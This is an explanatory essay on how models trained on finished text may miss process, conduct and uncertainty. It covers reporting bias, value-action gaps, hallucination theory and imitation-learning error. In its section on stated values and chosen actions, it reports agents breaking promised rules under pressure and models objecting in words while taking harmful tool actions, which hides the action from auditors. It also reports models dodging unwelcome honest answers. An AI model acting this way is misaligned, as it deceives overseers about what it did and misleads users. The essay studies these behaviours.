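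In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about the distribution of prime numbers. On 23 November, as Aaronson (November 2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This result concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers using almost the same formula as the more familiar determinant. Determinants can be computed quickly, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

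These results weaken the pattern that Gowers saw in August. The Riemann hypothesis rules out a whole class of exceptions, and VP ≠ VNP rules out every short method of a certain kind, so proving either is not naturally a matter of finding an example. The Unique Games proof seems closest to his cap-set test, at least in novelty. But Gowers also wanted a method that would be hard to stumble on by accident, and Moshkovitz's remark is about the construction, not how the model arrived at it. A large enough search might also turn up something that no person had thought of.

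The autumn's proofs refute the idea that a model cannot do research if it learns from tidied-up mathematics. That idea was inferred from Gowers's premise about what published proofs leave out. The new proofs do not refute the premise, because the contents of published proofs have not changed.

The step could have failed in several ways. The training data was never quite as tidy as "all they will typically see" suggests. Frieder and colleagues note that it also includes blogs, teaching material and question-and-answer sites, where people discuss mathematics more loosely, but they considered these a weak source to learn from. Gowers's own database is an unlikely explanation, since he described its platform as a very preliminary prototype when announcing a talk in March (Gowers, 2026).

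The likelier explanation is practice. During reinforcement learning, a model can run into thousands of dead ends that no author published. This is close to how Gowers says people learn, and to Fortnow's account of graduate school. If so, the model got its knowledge from finished proofs and learned how to use it through practice.

Models may also still be fairly poor at sensing which routes are promising, and make up for it in other ways. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, considers it a key ingredient that models have absorbed all of past mathematics, which no person can do. Gowers pointed out that a fast and well-read machine has less need to abandon bad routes early. We can't tell from the published proofs which explanation is right, because they are finished texts too. Someone would have to look at the searches behind them and check how many routes the model tried and how soon it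 gave up on the bad ones. Gowers suggested a different experiment, in which researchers would give weaker models, partly shielded from the mathematical literature, a carefully designed set of problems and see which kinds they solved.

### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, before any of the autumn proofs, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration that questioned the contest itself. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the text posted by Tao (2026), describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The proxy used to be reliable because a person who solved a famous problem had almost always understood something new on the way.

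William Thurston, a Fields medallist, had made a related argument in 1994. In a passage that Collas (2026) quotes, he rejected the idea that mathematicians measure progress in theorems deduced, and wrote that "what we are producing is human understanding". Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, draw on Thurston to explain that experienced readers want to know more than whether an argument is correct. They also look for which part resolves the main difficulty, which parts are new, and which are routine. This lets them guess how the method might carry over to another problem, and whether a small error would be fatal.

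This is a more favourable view of tidying than Medawar's or Gowers's. According to the declaration, a solution normally goes through years of talks, discussion and simplification until somebody can write it up for students. The people who do this often understand the result better than its discoverer did, and their textbook contains ideas that no recording of the discovery would have captured. The medallists complain that AI companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or an account of the new methods. In those cases readers get neither a record of the search nor a clear explanation of the result.

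Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one mathematician to absorb fully, and he thinks AI proofs may likewise need a community to interpret them. That seems a fair reply to anyone who expects one person to be able to understand each proof in full. However, the mathematicians who worked on the classification could ask one another what a step was for. People can ask a model the same question, but its answer may not be a record of the search, just as Llama's route to Cantor's theorem was not.

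## What people write about and what they do

Claims about how people behave are harder to check than a proof, which a mathematician can check line by line without knowing how its author found it. This is because text covers only the behavior that somebody thought worth writing down, and writers often care how that behavior will look. A model that learns about people from text may therefore misjudge how often things happen and what people do when no one is recording it.

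### Experiments that never became papers

We usually can't tell how much text is missing from a collection, because nobody has a list of what people might have written. Social science has a rare exception in TESS, a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments for researchers who win a competition for places. Reviewers vet each design first, so few of the unpublished experiments can have been hopeless from the start. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced what became of 221 of these experiments.

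Of every 100 experiments, about 41 supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, 37 gave mixed results, and 22 gave null results, which supported few or none. Roughly 60% of the experiments that supported the hypotheses appeared in print, compared with half of those with mixed results and only 20% of those with null results. Null results therefore made up less than 10% of the published experiments, but about 22% of all the experiments.

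Most of the loss happened before any editor saw the work. The researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and among the experiments they did write up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to publication. Franco and colleagues also read emails from 26 researchers who had left null results unwritten. Fifteen thought such results had no chance of publication, even when they found them interesting. Two others later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples that were easier to collect. A model trained on every journal in the field would learn of those two positive results but not of the null results that came first.

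### Murder, breathing and plane crashes

People also leave things out because everyone knows them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for the difference between how often something happens and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time".

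Their crash figures can be compared more directly, because the US government counts crashes. The last column here is calculated from the other two.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is rough because the web text also covers other years and countries. But a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, which is far too large a difference for the extra years and countries to explain.

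Gordon and Van Durme connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. We say "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs". The same habit lets readers infer some of what is left unsaid. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that early language models learned some of these unstated regularities but overestimated how plausible very rare events were.

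More recent evidence comes from models that learn from pictures and their captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied four things that captions tend to omit: where objects are, how many there are, what happens before or after, and what is absent. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a huge collection of web images, really describe position. They tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model trained on LAION, and found that neither more data nor a larger model helped it understand position or what happens before and after. It got about 12% of questions containing "not" right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to ignore the word.

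Kamath and colleagues also asked people to caption the same 100 pictures under different instructions. With a standard instruction, two captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instruction asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Asking for longer captions only produced more of what people already tended to mention.

The paper's title is probably too strong for current models. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored about 97% on both position and time but only 65% on negation. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from scale or better captions.

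### The hotels that said no

Writers also change what they report to suit their readers. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956) that people manage the impression they make on others much as actors do, and relax backstage. He had watched kitchen staff at a hotel in Shetland reroll half-used pats of butter and send them back to the dining room, presumably without telling the guests.

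The best-known study of the difference between what people say and what they do also involved hotels. In the early 1930s, when many white Americans were openly hostile to Chinese people, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple. They went to 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to each business to ask whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that answered, 118 said no.

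The design has weaknesses. The owner who answered the letter may not have been the clerk who had handed over the key. The question in the letter was about Chinese people in general, whereas the clerk met two particular people accompanied by a white professor. Nearly half of the businesses never replied, and they may have been friendlier than those that did. But the missing replies can't explain the result, because even if all 123 businesses that didn't reply would have said yes, 47% of the full list would still have refused in writing, compared with 0.4% in person.

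Researchers also dispute what the study measured. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers misread it. On their account a true attitude is a tendency to act, so LaPiere found a gap between attitudes and questionnaire answers, not between attitudes and behaviour. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, also insists that we can only infer attitudes from behaviour. Sechrest quotes LaPiere's complaint that social attitudes, as researchers measured them, were seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation", a description that would also fit much web text.

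Later research found a closer link than LaPiere's result suggests. Stephen Kraus pooled 88 studies in 1995 and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. General attitudes predict a single act poorly, but they are better predictors of a person's behaviour across many situations. So what people write about their values is useful evidence of what they do, but it can mislead badly in a particular case, as LaPiere's letters show.

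People's statements and actions leave different amounts of text, which is a problem for a model trained on text. A letter of refusal is already a document, but a welcome at the front desk might leave only two names in a hotel register, and a meal in a restaurant might leave nothing. The standards people profess therefore probably appear in training text more often than the ones they practise, though nobody seems to have counted.

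### Stated values and chosen actions in models

If models have learned mainly what people profess, they might state one set of values when asked and follow another when they have to choose. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested this with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic, such as health in Nigeria. A model first rated how much it agreed with a value. In a separate task, it chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it.

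The answers in the two tasks conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. The paper's headline measure, an F1 score, looks much worse for the same answers, at between 0.18 and 0.56 out of 1. It counts only how well the two tasks match on "disagree" answers, which were rarer because the models agreed with most values. Random answers would score about 0.3. The percentages make the models look more consistent than they were, since a model that said "agree" at random three-quarters of the time in each task would contradict itself in only 37.5% of cases. Overall, the models did better than chance but were not very consistent.

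The models were also inconsistent in different directions. GPT-3.5-turbo mostly rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. For example, it disagreed with social power and then chose to take charge. Claude Sonnet 4 more often endorsed a value and then chose against it. The idea that models profess high standards and practise low ones doesn't explain both patterns.

Choosing between two sentences is a limited form of action. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, instead had models write advice for people facing 4,941 everyday dilemmas, and used another model to judge which values the advice encouraged. Agreement with the models' stated values was between 0.40 and 0.50, compared with about 0.30 by chance. Asking the model to reason first lowered agreement in three of the four models tested. Some of the shortfall may come from errors by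 the judging model, since its labels matched human ones only moderately well.

People would not score perfectly on such tests either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 47 people and ten models the same questionnaire about ten basic values, followed by dilemmas from Reddit with four possible actions each. Declared and enacted values correlated at 0.41 in people and 0.32 in models. With only ten values to compare, that difference is too small to mean much. A much larger difference was that any two models made almost identical choices overall, while some pairs of people had nearly opposite priorities.

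### How much of the gap comes from the test

The size of the gap also depends on whether a model may decline to answer. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values for each of 24 models, one from direct questions and one from the model's choices in dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal" to the direct questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences counted. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation often fell to zero or below. A low correlation may therefore mean that a model has no settled preference, rather than that its choices contradict its stated values.

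Some evidence supports the other side. *STONIC* (2026) tested 35 model configurations and found that in ten, the values the model endorsed reliably predicted its later choices. Another seven failed at least one check, and the other 18 did not give usable data.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, avoid abstract values altogether and ask how models weigh two kinds of medical mistake. Suppose that a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and that the chance of illness is $p$. Diagnosing the illness has an expected cost of $1-p$, and ruling it out has an expected cost of $4p$, so a doctor should diagnose whenever

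$$4p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, whenever } p > 0.2.$$

If a model's stated weights for the two mistakes are four to one, but its threshold for acting is $p = 0.5$, its choices treat the mistakes as equally bad. Yamin and colleagues inferred models' weights from their choices in four diagnosis tasks, which also included an option to defer the decision. All the models had difficulty describing the weights that their choices implied.

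Most of these tests still measure what a model says it would do in an imagined case. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the task they picked. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, an effect equivalent to choosing an otherwise similar question instead about 86 times in 100. The researchers didn't ask the models how much they valued honesty, so the experiment doesn't measure a gap between what the models say and what they do, but a questionnaire would be unlikely to reveal this habit.

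Agents are a harder test because they can act while they talk. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models promised strong compliance with their rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. The promises did not help predict which runs would break the rules. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive call to an outside tool after a harmful request. In 8.6% of them, the model objected in words while taking the harmful action, so an auditor who read only its reply could have recorded a refusal. This happened in half of Llama-4-Scout's cases. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such calls.

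None of this shows that the gap comes from what people leave out of text, since the later stages of training could also change what a model says more than what it does. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) gives more reason to suspect a human source. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used statistics about groups to judge individuals, then condemned a hypothetical person for doing the same. People do this too, though less strongly. A model might learn the reasoning from statistics textbooks and the disapproval from nearly everywhere else, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

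### Which standard a model should learn

But people also write about conduct constantly. Court records describe fraud in detail, newspapers report when officials break their promises, and novelists often write about hypocrites. LaPiere's own article is a finished text from which a model can learn that hotels accepted Chinese guests in person but said by letter that they would refuse them. Text therefore does record conduct, though in a skewed way. Gordon and Van Durme point out that the skew varies by genre, so a model could in principle learn to allow for how often tabloids report murders. It would have more trouble with conduct that no genre covers.

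Professed standards may also be better for an AI to learn than actual behavior. A developer who wants an honest assistant would rather it copied what people say about honesty than how often they lie, and some developers now train models on written reasons for good conduct. LaPiere's hotels are a counterexample, because their practice was kinder than their policy. Statements can also be a poor guide to what people want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through example choices than through written instructions, apparently because they found the preferences hard to put into words.

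It also depends on the model's task. Advising a hotel on how to treat its guests calls for the best standards people have stated, but forecasting how many hotels will turn a guest away requires information about what clerks do. A forecast based on the letters would have been wildly wrong.

### A diary, a witness and a search log

A text's type doesn't always show whether it describes conduct or professes a standard. A diary can do both, even if its author expects no one else to read it. Diarists skip dull days, and many write for an older self whose good opinion they want. The entry "I must be more patient with Father" professes a standard, but it also suggests that the writer lost their temper that day.

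Witnesses giving sworn testimony have a very attentive audience and every reason to make themselves look good, but the other side's lawyer can challenge their story, and lying is a crime. Lawyers also ask about details nobody would volunteer, such as which hand held the key or whether the hall light was on. These questions have much the same effect as Kamath and colleagues' caption instructions, and they make transcripts a surprisingly good source on ordinary life. The sample is still skewed, because people rarely testify about days when nothing went wrong.

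A search log is different because typing a query is an action, and hardly anyone composes one to impress a reader. Like a recording of computer use, it captures behaviour without anyone having to describe it. It can show that a person who praises local shops in public looks up the same goods at a discount warehouse, but not whether they bought anything or were searching on a neighbour's behalf. If people knew that their logs would become training data, some would probably start searching for more respectable things.

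## What can be learned about thinking from its results

Drafts, failed attempts, null results and ordinary conduct are all scarce in finished text, so it is tempting to conclude that a model trained on such text can't learn how people think. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Finished text omits most of the process that produced it.
2. Training rewards a model only for matching the text.
3. A model does not learn what training does not reward.
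4. So a model of finished text lacks the process.

We can't tell from the proofs of autumn 2026 whether this is right about pretraining alone, because the models that produced them had probably also been trained with reinforcement learning. To find out, we have to go through the steps.

### Text that shows some of the work

The claim about omission holds for most documents, but not all. On forums, people post a broken program, try a suggestion, and report that it made things worse. Tutorials sometimes explain an error message and its cause. The programmers who maintain the Linux kernel argue over proposed changes on public mailing lists. In 2009 Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics, asking them to post ideas before they had worked them out. About six weeks and several hundred comments later, he announced that they had probably succeeded.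 The comments from this project, the first in a series called Polymath, include suggestions that failed and replies explaining why.

Even if only 1% of a ten-trillion-token collection recorded any of the process behind a document, that would be 100 billion tokens, or roughly a hundred lifetimes of reading at two hours a day.

The record is still incomplete. A Polymath comment is itself a small finished text, and nobody kept what its author tried on paper first. Forums are also biased, because people who don't know the answer to a question mostly don't reply.

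### What a score can teach

Pretraining rewards a model only for matching the text, although later stages of training reward other things. This describes how a model is scored, not what happens inside it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares models with people on this point. At one level of description a brain predicts its next sensory input, and nobody concludes from this that people don't think. The comparison doesn't show what any particular model has learned, but it does show that an argument from a model's training task to its internal mechanism needs a further premise.

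The premise that a model doesn't learn what training doesn't reward is false if "reward" means direct reward. Suppose a school worksheet contains the equation $x^2 - 7x + 12 = 0$, and the answer key gives 3 and 4 without any working. A model that can solve quadratic equations will give the right answers a high probability on every such worksheet, including ones it has never seen, while a model that can't will have to spread its probability over many small whole numbers. Training therefore rewards the method indirectly, through the answers.

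The same goes for any hidden cause that a model can infer from what it has read so far and use to improve its predictions. A model that has learned that bridges draw passengers away from ferries will better predict the text of the leaflet about Marl Point. People learn from finished text in much the same way. Ruan and colleagues suggest that readers of a research paper learn efficiently because they work out the author's reasoning as they read.

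### Different routes to the same page

But the teacher who wrote the worksheet probably didn't solve the equation. It's easier to choose the roots 3 and 4 first and multiply out $(x-3)(x-4)$. The model has to work from the equation back to the roots, so it has learned a different process from the teacher's that gives the same correct answers.

Statisticians say that a hidden quantity is identifiable if an unlimited amount of the data would settle its value. The thought $Z$ behind a text $X$ often isn't. Training on text can at best teach a model the left-hand side of

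$$p(X) = \sum_Z p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z),$$

and many different combinations on the right give the same total. For example, suppose that half of all leaflets about closed ferries open with the ferry and half with the bridge. Perhaps every author picks an opening at random. Or perhaps half the authors always start with the ferry and the other half never do. If each author writes one leaflet, then no number of leaflets will distinguish these explanations. Two leaflets from each author would.

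*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested a case where researchers know the true mechanism. It trained a model on the orbits of planets, then gave it small amounts of new information to see how it would extrapolate. The model predicted orbits very accurately, but when the researchers used it to predict the forces on the planets, the results fitted a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this gap to the one between Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, and Newton, who explained them. It notes that the forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

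The model was small by current standards, and the experiment concerned planets rather than authors. Still, the result shows that a model can make excellent predictions without learning the true mechanism. Whether a model has learned the mechanism can matter, because the researchers also found that models that did better on extrapolation tests of this kind did better after fine-tuning for new tasks that relied on the mechanism.

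A child who has memorised the multiplication tables up to 12 × 12 and a child who knows how to multiply hand in identical homework until someone sets 13 × 14. A large and varied collection of text contains many questions like 13 × 14, so it rules out many shortcuts. The process that remains isn't necessarily the one humans use, but it isn't necessarily worse either.

### A town whose population everyone looked up

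Even the best model cannot infer some hidden causes, because the writer had information that the model lacks. Suppose that writers always look up a town's population before they mention it, then state it without qualification. A model has been trained on thousands of such sentences, but none about the town of Marl Point. From what it has learned about the area, it has narrowed the population to ten equally likely figures.

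Let $r$ be the probability that the model gives to "I don't know", or to any other hedge. The remaining probability is best divided equally, so each figure gets $(1-r)/10$. Since the writer will certainly state one of the ten, the model's expected score is

$$\log\frac{1-r}{10}.$$

This is highest when $r = 0$, where it equals −2.30. If the model gave half its probability to "I don't know", which the writers never had to write, the score would drop to −3.00. Training therefore pushes $r$ towards zero, and the model never writes "I don't know". When it generates text, it states one of the ten figures as flatly as the writers do, and it is right one time in ten. A reader sees only that sentence, not the probabilities that show the model's uncertainty.

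Adding some admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve this. If one writer in twenty failed to find the figure and said so, the model would learn to write "I don't know" about one time in twenty and to guess the rest of the time. That rate would reflect how often writers lacked the figure, which has little to do with how often the model lacks it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern helps with the answer. Writers give the correct answer with some probability and otherwise say they don't know. In the town example, that probability is 1.

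Their bound depends on the singleton rate $s$, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Alan Turing had used the same quantity to estimate how much a sample has missed. If many of the birthdays in a collection appear only once, then there are probably many more that don't appear at all, and the model will have to guess those. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

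where $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration: how far the share of high-probability answers in the model's output differs from their share in the real text. Suppose that 20% of birthday examples are singletons and there are 100 million examples in all. With 364 wrong dates per person, the two middle terms come to only about 0.005 and 0.015, so the model must get at least 18% wrong, less $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its score.

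This theory covers only some of what a writer might know and a model might not, namely the facts that a limited collection of documents leaves out. The population of Marl Point is one such fact, and a few more documents about the town would supply it. In the theory, a model that perfectly matched the source of error-free text would make no errors. But when a columnist writes that it rained on her walk to the shops, the model can't learn to predict the rain from any number of other people's columns. Kalai and colleagues leave hidden context of this general kind for future work.

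### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. Its output would match human text very poorly, though, so this behaviour has to come from training with a different aim.

After pretraining, developers train models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. When a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess about Marl Point earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points, the guess earns $0.1 - 0.9L$ on average, so admitting ignorance scores better when the penalty is more than one-ninth of a point.

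In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple remedy for hallucinations on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a factual question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for errors, however, the same change raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52. The researchers want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worthwhile. Stating it was not enough to make the models cautious, since with penalties of three or nine points, all four would have scored better by declining every question.

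Models now differ widely in this respect. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to categorise 200 species of microbe that don't exist, and allowed "NA" as an answer. A third of the replies were made up, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. A model that answered "NA" to everything would have scored perfectly on this part of the test, and an invented species may be easier to decline than a real but obscure town. Even so, the habit of stating a figure flatly, learned from people who had looked it up, is clearly not permanent.

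### How a guess becomes evidence

A wrong figure can also lead to further errors. Once the model has written that Marl Point has 4,200 inhabitants, that sentence is part of the text it has to continue. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting mistake self-delusion, and the prize and the frog showed it in miniature. Here, let $\theta$ be the true population. A human writer would write 4,200 only after finding that figure, so when a human writes it,

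$$P(\theta = 4200 \mid \text{writes } 4200) = \frac{1 \times \frac{1}{10}}{1 \times \frac{1}{10} + 0 \times \frac{9}{10}} = 1.$$

A model that applies this rule to its own sentence becomes certain of a number it picked at random. Suppose that towns in the area have a clinic if they have more than 5,000 people, and that four of the ten possible figures are below that. Before writing anything, the model would correctly have put the chance that Marl Point has no clinic at 40%. After writing that the town has 4,200 people, it is sure there is no clinic, and it may tell somebody so.

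If the model instead treats its own words as an intervention, as in the game with the boxes, the odds stay where they were:

$$P(\theta = 4200 \mid do(\text{writes } 4200)) = \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

The chance that there is no clinic then stays at 40%. The figure on the page is probably still wrong, but the model no longer relies on it.

Self-delusion can even survive contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulate a copier that plays five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert it imitates knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. The copier picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing. If it treats its own pick as the expert's, it now puts the probability that machine 3 is the best at

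$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{3},$$

up from one-fifth before it played. A copier that learned only from the loss would put it at about 0.08. In sample runs of 20 rounds, two of the three copiers that counted their own picks as evidence settled on a poor machine. All three that treated their picks as interventions were mostly playing the best one by the end.

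Applying the remedy to language models is harder. No writer in the collection had a census figure of 8,000 in front of them and left 4,200 on the page, so the training text has no examples of how such a writer would continue. Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the model act, then having an expert who knows the hidden fact reveal what the expert would have done at that point, which requires an expert to be available during training. They describe doing this from stored records alone as an open problem, one that more records of the same kind would not solve.

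A model can also learn from the results of its own attempts. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same setting in every game, but the other five changed, and only the experts knew their settings. The experts never failed, so the model learned to predict that the lock would open after its own guesses too. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. Afterward, the model largely stopped predicting that its guesses would work. The researchers' measure of delusion, which is zero when the model's predicted chance of success matches the real chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still had no access to the five changing settings, and its success rate barely changed, from 16% to 17%.

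### Self-delusion in real models

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) found that two early chatbots, ChatGPT and GPT-4, nearly always answered yes-or-no questions with "yes" or "no" in the first token, before any working, and then justified the answer even if it was wrong. In one case GPT-4 said that 13 was a factor of 9,677, but when asked separately, it said that 13 was not. A person who opens with "no" has usually done the sum already, but the model had not, partly because it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token.

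*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning about moves on a grid and inserted one sentence claiming that a second look at the grid had shown a different move to be correct, although nobody had taken a second look. The model switched every time when it had been less than 70% sure of the move it would otherwise make, and in 62.5% of cases when it had been at least 95% sure. It treated the claim as though somebody had checked, which makes sense for a model whose training text came largely from people who do check when they say they have.

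A model has to tell its own words from other people's before it can treat them differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a pretrained version of Llama handled its own text much like text from other models. The version with further training was noticeably more certain about what came next when continuing its own text. In another model, OLMo-3, this difference was essentially absent after pretraining and appeared with fine-tuning. So later training seems to supply part of what the remedy needs. But greater certainty about the next token doesn't show that a model is cautious about an earlier guess, since a model that was doubling down on the guess might be more certain too.

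### The form of the argument that survives

The original argument fails because training can reward a model for learning things that the text doesn't show, but a narrower argument holds. Many processes could have produced the same finished text, and pretraining doesn't favor the human process over others that predict the text equally well, so the model isn't guaranteed to learn the human one. It may still learn parts of it, but researchers would have to test the model to find out, because they can't tell from the training text.

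This gives us reason to expect trouble on unfamiliar problems, where processes that agreed on all the training text may give different answers, and wherever the writers had seen something the model hasn't. A model that perfectly copies people who look things up will write as if it had looked things up, unless later training teaches it otherwise.

More records of human thinking would not necessarily help with that. A log of someone checking the census could teach a model that people check, which would be useful if the model can search. But the model would still need the census to find out how many people live in Marl Point.

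## Mistakes and dead ends as training data

Someone who learned to drive only by watching a perfect driver would never see a car drift towards the edge of its lane and get steered back. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving system that had learned only from correct driving and, on a real road, drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and showing the system how to return to the middle of the lane.

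Finished text has a similar gap, because authors usually delete their wrong steps. When a model makes a mistake, it has to continue a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

### How errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If a learner copies an expert and chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert gets into, it can make as many as $\varepsilon T^2$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps, rather than the $\varepsilon T$ one might expect.

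The square comes from tasks where one mistake leads to many more. In the worst case, a single wrong step leaves the learner lost, and every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then ruins $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this is about 5 wrong steps. A learner that recovered from each mistake immediately would average 0.1.

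Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations, then attempts the task itself. The expert labels each situation the learner reached, including the bad ones, with the right action. The learner trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. The extra loss is roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to $T$. But if the car has gone off a cliff, the expert can't recover either, and the extra loss may again grow with $T^2$.

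A simpler calculation shows why recovery matters for long solutions. Suppose that a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, independently, and that any error left in place spoils the answer. A 100-step solution is then free of error with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If the model notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and its chance of finishing 100 steps with no error left rises from 37% to $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. At that rate, the model could take 1,000 steps before its chance fell back to 37%. Real errors tend to cluster in hard problems, so the 37% is too low for a given average error rate. But the model is probably also least likely to notice the errors in hard problems, so the 90% may be too high.

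### When the penalty disappears

Foster and colleagues showed that a copier doesn't always need corrections to avoid the square. They assume that the learner trains with the logarithmic score, applies the same rule at every step, and is able to represent the expert's rule, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. With $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate rules, the extra cost is then at most of the order of

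$$\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

which grows only in proportion to $T$. Without further assumptions, even a method like DAgger can't improve on this.

This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, which took $\varepsilon$ as given. A longer demonstration contains more evidence about the expert's rule, so $\varepsilon$ can shrink as $T$ grows. If it shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, $\varepsilon T^2$ grows only like $T$. The learner makes fewer mistakes, though it still hasn't learned to recover from them. In Foster and colleagues' tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between copier and expert, measured on a common scale, did not widen as the task got longer. Their small experiments with language generation gave a similar but less tidy result.

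Language models do train with the logarithmic score and use the same parameters at every position. The other two assumptions, that the expert is deterministic and that the model can represent the expert's rule, fit writers badly. Two writers, or one writer on two days, will continue the same paragraph differently, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth in error can return when the expert is random. The ferry leaflet's writer also followed a rule that the model can't represent, because it depended on council minutes the model never saw. So their reply is more reassuring about a model that copies long division than about one that copies a historian's writing.

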